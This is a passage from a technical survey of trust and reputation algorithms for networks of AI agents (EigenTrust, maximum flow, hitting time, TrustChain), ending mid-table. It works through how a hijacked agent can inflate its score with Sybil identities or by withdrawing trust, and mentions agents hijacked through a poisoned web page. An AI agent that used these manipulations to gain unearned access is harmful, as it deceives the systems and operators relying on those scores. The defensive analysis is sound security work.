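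When several paths lead to the same agent, subjective logic first discounts the opinion along each path, then converts the results to counts and adds them. Suppose the planner also asks the searcher, trusts its advice as much as the first adviser's, and hears the same opinion of the tester. The combined opinion is (0.80, 0.09, 0.11), so the second adviser has nearly halved the uncertainty.

This is correct only if the advisers have separate evidence. If the searcher repeats what the coder told it, the planner learns nothing new from the searcher, and its uncertainty should stay at 0.20. If ten agents repeated the coder's opinion as their own, the formula would lower uncertainty to 0.02. The planner cannot detect the copying by doing arithmetic on the opinions. Agents could reduce the problem by reporting only what they have observed directly, but the planner would have to trust them to do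 so.

A reputation computation can also count the same evidence twice when no agent copies another. Suppose the coder recommends the tester and also recommends the searcher as a judge of testers. The planner then has three paths to the tester: through the coder, through the searcher, and through the coder and then the searcher. The planner's opinion of the coder appears on two of these paths, and the searcher's opinion of the tester also appears on two. Jøsang and Bhuiyan compare two remedies. One deletes the least certain path, which here is the longest. The other divides the evidence on each shared edge among the paths that use it.

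They tried this with every edge set to (0.9, 0, 0.1). The two short paths together gave a belief of 0.895 and an uncertainty of 0.105, and the long path alone gave 0.729 and 0.271. The division that minimised uncertainty left nothing for the long path, which is the same as deleting it. They took this as a strong indication that deletion loses no useful information. But they tested only one set of values, as they acknowledge, and they chose the division that made the answer most certain, which may not make it most accurate.

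Škorić and colleagues trace these problems to a mismatch between combining opinions, which adds evidence, and discounting them, which multiplies probabilities. One result is that the answer can depend on how the recommender divides its evidence into reports. Suppose the coder has seen the tester do eight good jobs, and the planner's opinion of the coder's advice is again (0.8, 0, 0.2). If the coder reports all eight jobs at once, the planner credits the tester with 3.6 good jobs. If the coder sends two reports of four jobs each and the planner combines them, the credit is 4.6. Eight reports of one job each produce a credit of 5.8, so the coder could promote the tester by reporting each job separately.

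Their alternative scales down the evidence itself. If the planner counts 80% of what the coder reports, eight jobs count as 6.4 whether they arrive in one report or eight. Škorić and colleagues build an algorithm on this rule that repeatedly updates every agent's opinions and works on any trust network without deleting paths. The rule's result depends on which end of a chain the calculation starts from, but they consider this harmless because evidence flows in only one direction.

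Other researchers use simpler rules. *LLM4Trust* defines trust along a chain as the lowest level on any of its edges, so links of 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.8 instead of the 0.72 that multiplying them would give. It found no generally accepted rule for parallel chains, so it defines the correct answer as the whole range from the weakest chain's level to the strongest's. It then tested whether language models could apply these rules to graphs of five agents. Most models almost always recognised that trust from *u* to *v* does not imply trust from *v* to *u*, but chains were much harder. Without guidance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the expected answer 5% of the time, below the 20% expected from random guessing. When the prompt contained rules from the trust literature, it gave the expected answer 100% of the time. Evidently it could do the reasoning but had been using a different rule. A developer who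 asks a language model to judge a stranger from a trust graph should therefore specify the rule.

### EigenTrust

Path methods give each observer its own answer and become complicated in large graphs. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, instead compute one global score for each participant. They designed the algorithm for file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered requests with fake or damaged files.

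Each agent first subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with another agent from its satisfactory ones, to get $s_{ij}$. It replaces negative totals with zero and scales the rest so that they sum to 1:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik}, 0)}$$

If a planner has received 12 good and 2 bad results from a coder, and 10 good and no bad results from a searcher, it subtracts the bad results from the good and gives each agent a score of 10. It then divides each score by their sum, 20, to get a trust value of 0.5 for each. Without this scaling, a malicious agent could give its accomplices arbitrarily high ratings.

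The agents then weight one another's opinions. Everybody starts with the same score, and in each round an agent's new score is the sum of the trust it receives, weighted by the current scores of the agents that give it:

$$t_j^{\text{new}} = \sum_i c_{ij}\, t_i, \qquad \text{or in matrix form} \qquad \mathbf{t}^{\text{new}} = C^{\top}\mathbf{t}$$

$C^{\top}$ is the transpose of the trust table, with rows and columns swapped. The planner's new score is the searcher's whole score plus half of the coder's. The searcher gets half of the planner's and half of the coder's, and the coder gets half of the planner's.

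| Round | Planner | Searcher | Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.458 | 0.333 | 0.208 |
| Limit | 4/9 = 0.444 | 3/9 = 0.333 | 2/9 = 0.222 |

At the limit, another round leaves the scores unchanged, so $\mathbf{t} = C^{\top}\mathbf{t}$. This vector is the left principal eigenvector of $C$, which gives the algorithm its name. The scores converge in this example because every agent can reach every other along trust edges, and because the graph has loops of two and three steps, which keeps the scores from oscillating forever. Each score is also the long-run share of time that a random walker spends at that agent, if the walker moves from agent $i$ to agent $j$ with probability $c_{ij}$. For the planner, this share is 4/9.

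A group of agents that trust only one another would trap this walker and collect all the reputation. Kamvar and colleagues prevent this with seed agents, which they call pre-trusted peers. With probability $a$, the walker returns to a seed instead of following a trust edge:

$$\mathbf{t} = (1-a)\,C^{\top}\mathbf{t} + a\,\mathbf{p}$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}$ distributes the returns among the seeds. An agent that trusts nobody also gets $\mathbf{p}$ as its row. With $a = 0.2$ and the planner as the only seed, the scores are 0.510 for the planner, 0.286 for the searcher and 0.204 for the coder. If the coder is the only seed instead, the scores are 0.367, 0.286 and 0.347, in the same order. The coder's score rises by 70% even though nobody's experience of its work has changed, so a compromised seed would be a serious problem. Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing very few seeds, such as the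 network's designers.

An observer can make the score personal by choosing itself as the seed. Kamvar and colleagues suggest instead that each agent combine the global scores with its own local trust. An agent can then avoid a service that has treated it badly, even if the service treats everyone else well.

#### What EigenTrust's simulations found

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on a simulated file-sharing network with 63 honest peers, three of them seeds. Honest peers accidentally supplied bad files 5% of the time. In one test, 40% of all peers belonged to a malicious group whose members supplied only bad files and vouched for one another. About 87% of downloads were bad when peers chose their sources at random, compared with around 10% when they used EigenTrust. This result depended on the seeds, because without them the group's mutual ratings greatly raised its scores.

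Attackers did more damage when they sometimes behaved well. In a network where 20 of 73 peers were malicious, bad downloads peaked at 28% when the malicious peers supplied genuine files half of the time. Attackers could also split the work, with some supplying only genuine files, earning good reputations and giving all their trust to accomplices that supplied only bad files. Together they needed about 400 genuine uploads to cause 5,000 bad downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when every attacker mixed good and bad files.

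That attack works because EigenTrust uses one score for both kinds of trust. Kamvar and colleagues assume that peers who are honest about files are also likely to be honest in their ratings, so a good worker becomes a trusted rater. Kumar and colleagues separate the two roles by using fairness and goodness scores. A single score also combines different skills. *TrustFlow* (2026) instead gives each AI agent a vector of reputations by topic.

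In simulations where peers always downloaded from the source with the highest score, a popular peer gained more reputation with every download until it served nearly every request it could answer. Kamvar and colleagues therefore made a peer's chance of being selected proportional to its score and reserved a 10% chance for peers with a score of zero, so that newcomers could earn a reputation. An attacker can exploit this 10% chance by continually creating new identities.

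These experiments assumed that the network computed the scores correctly. In the distributed version, peers compute one another's scores and settle disagreements by majority vote. A malicious group with more than 40% of the peers could influence the result. The algorithm also does not address an attacker that sends one virus in every hundred files. For agents that write software or move money, one harmful act could outweigh all the good ones.

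### The cost of reversing the matrix

Leaving out the transpose changes what the formula measures. Balija, Singal and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Fabric*, propose an infrastructure for AI agents from different organisations and include a reputation formula based on PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them:

$$\mathbf{T} = \alpha W \mathbf{T} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{e}$$

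They define $w_{ij}$ as the trust that agent $i$ places in agent $j$, and each row of $W$ sums to 1. The vector $\mathbf{e}$ holds every agent's base trust, which they say may be uniform. For agent $i$, the first term is $\alpha\sum_j w_{ij}T_j$, which is $\alpha$ times the weighted average score of the agents that $i$ trusts. The sum should be over the agents that trust $i$.

If $\mathbf{e}$ is uniform, every agent gets the same score, even if everyone trusts one agent and nobody trusts another. Suppose all scores equal the base value $e$. Their average is also $e$, so the right-hand side is $\alpha e + (1-\alpha)e = e$, and the equation holds. This is the only solution when $\alpha$ is below 1.

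With a seed, the mistake is harder to notice. If all the base trust goes to the planner and $\alpha = 0.8$, the reversed formula produces these scores:

| | Planner | Searcher | Coder | Newcomer nobody trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the transpose | 0.510 | 0.286 | 0.204 | 0 |
| Without it | 0.510 | 0.408 | 0.367 | 0.408 |

The three original agents have the same ranking in both rows, and the planner has the same score. The error shows in the newcomer's score, which is higher than the coder's even though the newcomer has done no work and no agent trusts it. The reversed formula produces this score because the newcomer has declared full trust in the planner. An attacker could create any number of such newcomers. As printed, the formula gives fake identities an unearned reputation, although Balija and colleagues say that it makes the system more robust against Sybil attacks.

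Their simpler local score has a similar problem. They describe it as the average weight of an agent's incoming trust edges, but the equation averages its outgoing edges. On the example table, the searcher would get the top score of 1.0 because it puts all its trust in one agent. These may be notation errors that a working implementation would not share. Škorić and colleagues give a similar formula with the indices in the right order, rater first, so that the rater's reputation weights its rating.

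Developers can catch a missing transpose by adding a test agent with no incoming trust and checking that its score is zero. The untransposed matrix is correct for a different calculation, in which agents repeatedly average one another's beliefs. In that calculation, the eigenvector that EigenTrust computes measures each agent's influence on the final belief.

### Maximum flow from an observer

Another family of methods treats each trust edge as a pipe with a capacity equal to its weight. Observer $i$'s score for agent $k$ is the largest net flow that can travel from $i$ to $k$ if no edge carries more than its capacity and every agent in between passes on exactly as much as it receives:

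$$0 \le f_{ab} \le c_{ab}, \qquad \sum_a f_{ab} = \sum_d f_{bd} \quad \text{for every agent } b \text{ other than } i \text{ and } k$$

The planner's score of the searcher is 1.0, the sum of 0.5 along the direct edge and 0.5 through the coder. The searcher's score of the coder is 0.5. The only path goes through the planner, and although the searcher can send 1.0 to the planner, the edge from the planner to the coder carries only 0.5.

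| Observer | Planner | Searcher | Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Searcher | 1.0 | – | 0.5 |
| Coder | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |

The maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of edges that must be cut to separate the observer from the target. The edge from planner to coder has a capacity of 0.5, and cutting it separates the coder from everyone, so no observer can give the coder more than 0.5. Fake identities that vouch for the coder cannot raise this limit unless agents that the observer can reach start to trust them.

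Maximum flow also avoids one form of double counting. When several paths share an edge, they share its capacity, so nobody needs to delete a path or divide its evidence. Copied opinions can still be counted twice, because an agent that trusts the coder only on another's word can draw its own edge to the coder.

In the example, the searcher and the planner give the coder the same score, although only the planner has worked with it. Flow does not weaken with distance, so a chain of ten edges, each with a capacity of 0.5, carries as much as one such edge. A designer who wants to give direct experience more weight has to add a penalty for path length. The scaled trust table is also not ideal here, since it gives every truster a total capacity of 1 whether it has seen three jobs or three thousand. Capacities based on the amount of evidence, or on the money an agent would risk, would preserve that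 difference.

Advogato, an online community of open-source developers, rated its members by network flow from a small set of seed accounts. Everyone saw the same ratings because the flow started from those seeds rather than from each observer's own account.

### Inferring trust backwards and sideways

All of these methods follow trust edges forwards, from truster to trustee. *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) also tries inferences that go backwards along an edge or jump between agents with similar opinions. It defines four elementary steps as operations on a matrix $B$ of existing trust. The last column applies each step to the three-agent network, where the searcher has no edge to the coder.

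| Step | Inference | Matrix | Does the searcher come to trust the coder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct propagation | $i$ trusts $j$ and $j$ trusts $k$, so $i$ trusts $k$ | $B$ | Yes, through the planner |
| Co-citation | $i$ and $j$ both trust $k$, and $j$ also trusts $l$, so $i$ trusts $l$ | $B^{\top}B$ | No |
| Transpose trust | $i$ trusts $j$, so $j$ trusts $i$ | $B^{\top}$ | Yes, because the coder trusts the searcher |
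| Trust coupling | $i$ trusts $j$, and $j$ and $k$ trust the same agent, so $i$ trusts $k$ | $BB^{\top}$ | Yes, because the planner and the coder both trust the searcher |

The algorithm combines the four matrices in a weighted sum and applies the result repeatedly to reach agents further away in the graph. It predicts trust separately for each pair of agents, so an agent's score can differ depending on which agent is evaluating it.

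Transpose trust contradicts the idea that trust in one direction is no evidence of trust in the other. It may be a fair guess about people who return favours, but it would be dangerous among AI agents, because an attacker decides whom its own agent trusts. A hijacked coder could gain the planner's trust by declaring trust in the planner. Trust coupling has the same weakness, since the attacker can copy the planner's list of trusted agents. Co-citation lets a fake identity promote an accomplice by trusting both the accomplice and a popular agent.

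Guha and colleagues tested their methods on Epinions, a product review site whose users could mark one another as trusted or distrusted. The site paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, which gave reviewers a reason to cheat. The data covered 131,829 users and 841,372 links, 85% of which were trust links. The researchers hid 3,250 links, one at a time, and used 81 versions of the algorithm to predict whether each was trust or distrust.

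The best version was wrong 6.4% of the time, compared with 15% for always guessing "trust". On a balanced sample, where guessing would be wrong half the time, it was wrong 14.7% of the time. It gave direct propagation and co-citation weights of 0.4 each and the other two steps 0.1 each.

How the continuous score was converted into "trust" or "distrust" mattered more than the choice of steps. With a single threshold based on the overall share of trust, the best version's error on the balanced sample was 25.3%. The 14.7% error came from comparing the target's score with those of users the truster had already judged, and taking the majority verdict among the users with the closest scores. With this method, direct propagation alone had an error of 16.2% and co-citation alone 15.9%. The balanced sample had 996 links and the researchers picked the best of 81 versions, so the small advantage of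 combining all four steps could be due to chance.

Co-citation's success surprised Guha and colleagues because co-citation by itself does not treat trust as transitive. Under co-citation, "$i$ trusts $j$" and "$j$ trusts $k$" imply nothing about $i$ and $k$. It works when people who agree about one user also agree about others. So a formula's success at predicting trust from a graph is weak evidence that trust passed along the chains in that graph. The experiment also does not show whether inferring reverse trust helps, because the researchers tried transpose trust only as a tenth of the mixture. Kumar and colleagues got mixed results from copying reverse ratings, which suggests that the answer depends on the network.

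#### Passing on distrust

Distrust is harder to chain than trust. If the planner distrusts the coder and the coder distrusts the tester, the planner might conclude that the tester is good, because an agent it distrusts also distrusts the tester. Or it might conclude that the tester must be even worse than the coder, if even an incompetent coder distrusts it. Multiplying negative numbers gives the first answer, but it can also lead an agent to distrust itself when a loop of edges contains an odd number of distrust links. EigenTrust avoids the issue by turning negative ratings into zeros, since the walker cannot take a step with negative probability.

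Guha and colleagues compared three ways of handling distrust. One ignored it, another let it spread along chains like trust, and the third applied it for only one step, so that a user ignores the opinions of anyone they distrust. With direct propagation and the simple threshold, ignoring distrust produced a 50% error on the balanced sample, no better than guessing. One-step distrust reduced this to 25%. Letting distrust spread gave 45%, and on the full sample its 37% error was more than twice that of always guessing "trust". The differences were much smaller with the majority conversion, but one-step distrust still had the lowest error.

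Later work on Epinions data also found that negative information helps. *PIN-TRUST* (2016) combines stated trust, stated distrust and trust implied by users' behaviour, and improved prediction accuracy by up to 50.4% relative to existing methods. Both studies checked predictions against what users said about each other, so predicting trust in a user who had fooled everyone would count as correct.

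## What a compromised agent can gain: theorems on manipulation

EigenTrust, with the planner as its only seed, gave the coder a score of 0.204 in the three-agent network. An attacker who hijacks the coder can raise this score with only one Sybil identity. The coder moves all of its trust from the planner and the searcher to the Sybil, which trusts only the coder.

Write $p$, $s$, $c$ and $x$ for the scores of the planner, the searcher, the coder and the Sybil. Without restarts, the scores have to satisfy

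$$p = s, \qquad s = 0.5p, \qquad c = 0.5p + x, \qquad x = c$$

The first two equations hold only if $p$ and $s$ are both zero, so the coder and the Sybil absorb all of the reputation.

If EigenTrust's random walker restarts at the planner with probability 0.2, the equations become

$$p = 0.2 + 0.8s, \qquad s = 0.4p, \qquad c = 0.4p + 0.8x, \qquad x = 0.8c$$

The first two give $p = 0.2/0.68 = 0.294$. Putting the fourth into the third gives $c = 0.4p/(1 - 0.64) = 0.327$.

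| | Planner | Searcher | Coder | Sybil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.510 | 0.286 | 0.204 | – |
| After the attack | 0.294 | 0.118 | 0.327 | 0.261 |

The coder has gone from the lowest score to the highest, and together with its Sybil it holds 0.588 of all reputation. Most of the coder's gain depends on the Sybil. If the coder withdrew its trust without using a Sybil, EigenTrust would send the walker from the coder back to the planner, and the coder's score would rise to 0.222.

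A second Sybil would not raise the coder's score any further. *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) proves that one Sybil in a two-way loop is the best attack when every restart goes to the observer, because the loop already returns the walker to the attacker as fast as possible. If restarts were spread evenly over all agents, each extra Sybil would also receive a share of the restarts. With enough Sybils, the coder's score would approach 0.444 and the Sybils' combined score would approach 0.556, leaving almost nothing for the honest agents.

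### Copying the whole graph

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can stop agents from using Sybils to improve their rank, unless it gives every agent the same score. A function is symmetric if relabelling the agents only relabels their scores, so that an agent's score depends only on its position in the graph. EigenTrust without seeds is symmetric, so the theorem applies to it.

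*Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) sketches a short proof. Suppose the planner ranks above the coder. The coder creates a fake copy of every other agent, with the same trust edges among the copies as among the originals, and connects itself to the copies just as it is connected to the originals. Swapping each agent with its copy leaves this doubled graph unchanged, so a symmetric function must give the real planner and the fake planner the same score. The attacker therefore has an identity that ranks at least as high as the real planner. If the real planner still ranks above the coder, that identity is the fake planner. Otherwise, it is the coder itself.

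In the example without restarts, the planner, searcher and coder started with scores of 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222. Suppose the coder splits its trust equally among the planner, the searcher and the fake copy of each. The planner, its copy and the coder then score 0.222 each, and the searcher and its copy score 0.167 each. The coder's score has not changed, but it now ties for first place, and the attacker's three identities (the coder and the two copies) together hold 61% of the reputation.

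The theorem does not apply to a score computed from one observer's position, because the attacker cannot copy the observer. If the planner is the observer, every walk or flow starts at the real planner and can reach a fake planner only through the coder. Swapping the two planners would change where the calculation starts, so their scores need not be equal. A seed breaks the symmetry in the same way, even when all observers see the same scores. Tang calls any global score "symmetric", which blurs this point, but also notes that the theorem need not apply to a global score that relies on a set of pre-trusted agents.

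Escaping the theorem only makes resistance possible. The attack that raised the coder to 0.327 worked against a formula with a seed.

### Scores that the coder cannot raise

That attack succeeded because EigenTrust counts every visit by the walker, so the coder gains when the walker returns to it. A formula can avoid this by ignoring whatever happens after the walker, or the flow, first reaches the coder.

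Tang calls a score value-strategyproof if no agent can raise its own score with Sybils or false reports, and rank-strategyproof if no agent can use them to overtake an agent that ranked above it.

Maximum flow is value-strategyproof, because any flow that leaves the coder for a Sybil must first have reached the coder. But it is not rank-strategyproof. The planner scores the searcher at 1.0, and half of that flow passes through the coder. If the coder deletes its edge to the searcher, the searcher's score falls to 0.5, which ties it with the coder.

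The shortest-path score, which is 1 divided by the number of steps from the observer, has both properties. Deleting edges can lower the scores only of agents whose shortest path from the observer runs through the coder. Those agents are further from the observer than the coder is, so they already rank below it.

More generally, a score built from paths is value-strategyproof if lengthening a path never increases its contribution and an attacker cannot increase the total by splitting one path among several identities. Counting only the best path to each agent also protects ranks, because the best path to a higher-ranked agent never runs through the attacker.

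Random walks can also give a value-strategyproof score. Sheldon and Hopcroft proposed the hitting-time score, which is the probability that the walker visits an agent at least once before it restarts. Liu and colleagues studied a personalised version in which every walk starts at the observer. With a restart probability of 0.2, the planner's hitting-time score is 0.667 for the searcher and 0.588 for the coder. The coder's score equals the combined score of the coder and its Sybil in the EigenTrust attack, because in that attack the pair trapped every walk that reached the coder until the next restart. The hitting-time score already gives the coder full credit for those walks, so the coder gains nothing by trapping them.

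The coder can still lower the searcher's score by withdrawing its trust. The walker has a 0.4 chance of reaching the coder before the searcher, and from the coder it has a 0.667 chance of going on to reach the searcher. Withdrawing trust removes the product of these chances, 0.267, from the searcher's score. The searcher drops to 0.4 and the coder overtakes it. Sheldon and Hopcroft proved that, in their original version, no agent can in this way overtake another whose score is at least twice its own.

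The theorem by Liu and colleagues gives an agent's best manipulation under each of five formulas when the agent wants a high score for itself and low scores for its rivals. It assumes that no honest agent trusts a Sybil.

| Formula | Best manipulation |
|---|---|
| PageRank, restarts anywhere | Withdraw trust from everyone, and exchange trust with as many Sybils as possible |
| PageRank, restarts at the observer | Withdraw trust from everyone, and exchange trust with one Sybil |
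| Hitting time, restarts anywhere | Withdraw trust from everyone, and have as many Sybils as possible trust the attacker |
| Hitting time, restarts at the observer | Withdraw trust from everyone, and create no Sybils |
| Average of all ratings | Rate everyone else at zero, and have as many Sybils as possible give the attacker top ratings |

In all five cases, an attacker gains by saying nothing good about anyone else. If an agent suddenly withdraws trust from others whose work has not changed, this may therefore be an early sign that it has been compromised, although an honest agent could do the same if its needs had changed.

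### Adding up the scores of all the fakes

Maximum flow limits each identity's score but not the number of identities that can have that score. Suppose the coder gives all its trust to one Sybil, which gives all its trust to a second, and so on along a chain of 100. The planner's edge to the coder has the lowest capacity on every path, so the planner scores each of the 100 Sybils at 0.5, the same as the coder.

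How much the attacker gains from the chain depends on how the planner uses the scores. If the planner gives one job to the agent with the highest score, the attacker gains little. If it accepts bids from any agent above 0.4, the attacker has 101 qualified bidders. If it chooses agents at random in proportion to their scores, as Kamvar and colleagues recommended for EigenTrust, the attacker gets about 99% of the jobs.

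Sven Seuken and David Parkes studied this problem in systems where agents do work for one another and decide whom to serve by looking at what each has contributed. In 2011 they published a proof that no such system can be safe from Sybils if it meets three reasonable requirements:

- An agent gets a positive score once a path of reported work connects it to the observer.
- Agents with no connections do not affect anyone's score.
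- Apart from the observer, an agent's name does not affect its score.

In the proof, the attacker has done some work for the observer. A newcomer then earns a score by doing enough work for the attacker, and the observer serves the newcomer in return. The attacker could replace the newcomer with a Sybil and report that the Sybil did the same work. By the third requirement, the observer would have to serve the Sybil too, so the attacker would receive work for a contribution that never took place.

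Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found a gap in this argument. Seuken and Parkes had treated the attack as free, but the attacker first had to do real work for the observer. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction. To state the result properly, Stannat and colleagues define the profit of an attack as the sum of the scores that honest agents give to all of the attacker's identities. The cost is the score the attacker would have if all those identities were merged into one, which leaves only the reputation it earned from honest agents:

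$$\omega^{+} = \sum_{i \in V} \sum_{s \in S} R_i(G'_i, s), \qquad \omega^{-} = \sum_{i \in V''} R_i(G''_i, \bar{s})$$

Here $R_i$ is the score given by honest agent $i$, $S$ is the set of the attacker's identities, $G'_i$ is the graph $i$ sees after the attack, and $G''_i$ is the same graph with the identities merged into the single agent $\bar{s}$. An attack is strongly beneficial if it yields a profit at no cost, or if $\omega^{+}/\omega^{-}$ grows without limit as the attacker adds identities. It is weakly beneficial if the ratio stays below some constant.

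The attack in the original proof is at best weakly beneficial under these definitions. But Stannat and colleagues recover the impossibility result by strengthening the first requirement. If adding a second Sybil next to the first does not lower the first one's score, then $m$ Sybils collect at least $m$ times as much as one, while the attacker's real contribution stays the same. They prove a similar result for Sybils in a chain.

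Maximum flow is vulnerable to both. From the planner's point of view, the merged coder has a score of 0.5, and a chain of $m$ Sybils raises the total to $0.5(m+1)$. Stannat and colleagues point out that maximum flow still passes Cheng and Friedman's test, because the test compares the scores of single identities without adding them up.

The following conditions together rule out strongly beneficial attacks, as measured by scores. An agent can have a positive score only if a path connects it to the observer. Its score must not exceed the weakest link on a path, and several paths together must not contribute more than the sum of their separate contributions. Several Sybils attached to the same agent must not have a larger total score than one Sybil would have there, and the total score along a chain must stay finite however long the chain grows.

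The last two conditions are both necessary because an attacker can combine branches and chains into a tree. Suppose a designer tries to fix maximum flow by reducing it by 20% at each step. A single chain behind the coder can then bring the total to at most $0.5/(1-0.8) = 2.5$. But each identity can split its trust equally between two new Sybils, and the split doesn't lower either one's score because at most 0.5 can reach them anyway. The number of identities doubles at each level while their scores fall by only 20%, so each level's total is 1.6 times that of the level before.

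Random-walk scores satisfy the condition on Sybils attached to the same agent because the walker can follow only one edge at a time. This also lowers the scores of honest agents. If an honest coder recommends ten excellent testers, the testers split the score that one of them would have had alone.

Limiting scores also does not limit the work an attacker can obtain. Personalised PageRank scores never add up to more than 1, so no attack is strongly beneficial in terms of scores. But Stannat and colleagues note that an attacker with one Sybil can still obtain unlimited work relative to what it contributed. For instance, an agent that stays at the top of the ranking can be chosen repeatedly.

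### The price of resistance

A formula that gave every agent the same score would be impossible to manipulate, but nobody would learn anything from it. The shortest-path score partly shares this flaw, because the planner gives the same score to every agent it has dealt with, whether an agent has delivered one good patch or a thousand.

Tang measures how informative a formula is by comparing its scores with the agents' true reliability $\theta_j$, which is known in a simulation:

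$$I = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(f_i(G, v_j) - \theta_j\right)^2$$

Here $f_i(G, v_j)$ is the score that agent $i$ sees for agent $v_j$, so a lower $I$ means a more informative formula. Tang expected PageRank and EigenTrust to be the most informative, followed by hitting time, maximum flow and shortest path, roughly the reverse of their order by resistance to manipulation. According to a summary by Liu and colleagues, Tang, Seuken and Parkes (2010) later found in *Hybrid Transitive Trust Mechanisms* that maximum flow and shortest path were less informative than PageRank and hitting time without manipulation.

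Tang proposed combining formulas so that a designer could choose a point between them. One mixture takes a fraction $\alpha$ of each score from PageRank and the rest from maximum flow, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. No manipulation can raise an agent's score in this mixture by more than $0.5\alpha$, because an attacker cannot raise the maximum-flow part and cannot push its PageRank above 0.5. The PageRank limit is 0.5 because a walker in a two-way loop spends only every other step at the attacker.

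The other mixture gives hitting time a weight of $\alpha$ and shortest path a weight of $1-\alpha$. No attacker can overtake an agent that leads it by at least $\alpha$. An agent with such a lead cannot be further from the observer than the attacker is, so the attacker cannot lengthen the path to it. The attacker can at most remove the hitting-time part of that agent's score, which is no more than $\alpha$.

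Tang tested this mixture in a simulated file-sharing network of 50 agents, between 5% and 40% of them malicious. The error fell as the weight moved from shortest path to hitting time, and it was lowest at $\alpha = 0.9$, although the difference from pure hitting time was within the margin of error. But at $\alpha = 0.9$ the theorem protects only an agent that leads the attacker by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hardly any protection. The malicious agents in the simulation supplied bad files but never manipulated the scores, so the results show how much resistance to manipulation increases the error when no agent attempts manipulation.

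Resistant formulas have an advantage when some agents manipulate, because manipulation makes the scores from other formulas wrong. In simulations by Liu and colleagues where strategic agents created Sybils, personalised hitting time was more informative than global hitting time and both versions of PageRank. So the apparent trade-off between resistance and accuracy comes partly from measuring accuracy only among honest raters. Resistant formulas still disadvantage honest agents whose position in the graph resembles a Sybil's.

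MeritRank, an algorithm published in 2022, is designed for Sybil tolerance, which means that an attacker may gain something from fake identities, but the gain stays bounded however many the attacker creates. The algorithm calculates scores using random walks from a seed. Contributions count for less with distance from the seed, with age, and when the agent depends on a single connection to the rest of the network.

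The second reduction is aimed at Sybils, which are typically reachable only through the attacker. If the planner used it to halve the scores of agents reachable only through one other agent, the Sybil in the EigenTrust attack would fall from 0.261 to 0.131. But a new testing agent that only the coder has worked with would also lose half its score, because nothing in the graph distinguishes it from a Sybil.

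### Trust that the attacker did not earn

A stranger who creates a thousand Sybils gains nothing under any formula that starts from an observer or a seed, as long as no honest agent trusts any of them, because the walker never reaches them and the flow to them is zero. A hijacked coder, however, already has the planner's trust of 0.5. Every theorem so far takes the trust edges of honest agents as given and concerns only how much the attacker can add to the resulting score. A value-strategyproof formula guarantees that the hijacked coder scores no higher than it did before, but its old score may already have been enough to get it access to the customer database.

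Stannat and colleagues count the honest work behind an identity as the attacker's investment. If the ratio of gain to investment is bounded, an attacker who wants to take more out of the system must put more in. In a hijacking, however, the coder's owner made that investment, and the attacker may have only poisoned a web page. The bound then no longer limits what the attacker can take relative to what it put in itself.

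Some defences against Sybils use existing social links to limit how many fake identities can get in for each trust edge from an honest agent to an attacker. They assume that attackers need time and effort to create such edges. But an attacker who hijacks an agent gains all of its incoming edges at once, and gains the most by hijacking the most widely trusted agents. Established identities are also worth more than new ones to their legitimate owners. Tang describes a field experiment in which an eBay seller with a high reputation earned 8.1% more on average under its established identity than under new ones.

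The hijacked coder can also pass its trust on to a new identity. Under maximum flow, one edge from the coder gives the new identity a score of up to 0.5 with the planner. If the planner then discovers the hijacking and deletes its edge to the coder, that flow stops. But the new identity keeps any trust edges it has meanwhile earned by doing a few honest jobs for the planner or the searcher.

Another approach is to limit the harm an agent can do rather than its score. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol for a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another. The protocol lets honest members interact reliably while limiting the damage from each malicious one. This is closer to what the planner needs, because the limit holds without anyone having to identify hijacked agents in advance. But the limit is per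 member, so the system also needs some control over how many memberships one attacker can hold. If an agent can delete a database in one step, even the permitted damage may be too much.

### What TrustChain uses and leaves exposed

*Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, June 2026) proposes applying several of these results to AI agents and other software services. It adds trust scores to TrustChain, a protocol in which each participant keeps a chain of signed records of its dealings. The document is not a standard but an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expires on 11 December 2026. Working implementations exist in two programming languages.

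When the planner gives the coder a job, the planner signs a proposal and the coder signs a matching agreement. Neither can invent a dealing with the other, because the other's signature would be missing. Each signed half adds 0.5 to an edge from its signer to the other party. The trust score of an agent that is not a seed is then a product of three factors:

$$\text{trust} = \min\!\left(\frac{F}{3}, 1\right) \times \text{integrity} \times \min\!\left(\frac{n}{5}, 1\right)$$

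$F$ is the maximum flow from the seeds to the agent, divided by the total capacity of the edges leaving the seeds. Integrity is the share of the agent's chain that passes the signature and sequence checks before the first error, and $n$ is the number of different partners the agent has dealt with. If $F$ is zero, the score is zero, a rule Iftode calls the Sybil gate.

Cheng and Friedman's impossibility theorem does not apply to the scheme because it uses seeds, and the gate excludes fake agents that deal only with one another. Because of the flow calculation, a compromised agent cannot increase its own $F$ by adding Sybils behind it. But it can increase the other factor, because fake partners count toward the number of partners.

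Suppose the planner is the seed and each pair among the planner, searcher and coder has completed ten dealings. Every edge has a weight of 5, and $F$ is 1 for both the searcher and the coder. Each has two partners, so each scores $1/3 \times 2/5 = 0.133$. The hijacked coder then creates five Sybils, signs 20 dealings with each of them, and has them deal with one another.

| | Flow $F$ | Partners | Trust |
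|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 1 | 2 | 0.133 |
| Coder before the attack | 1 | 2 | 0.133 |
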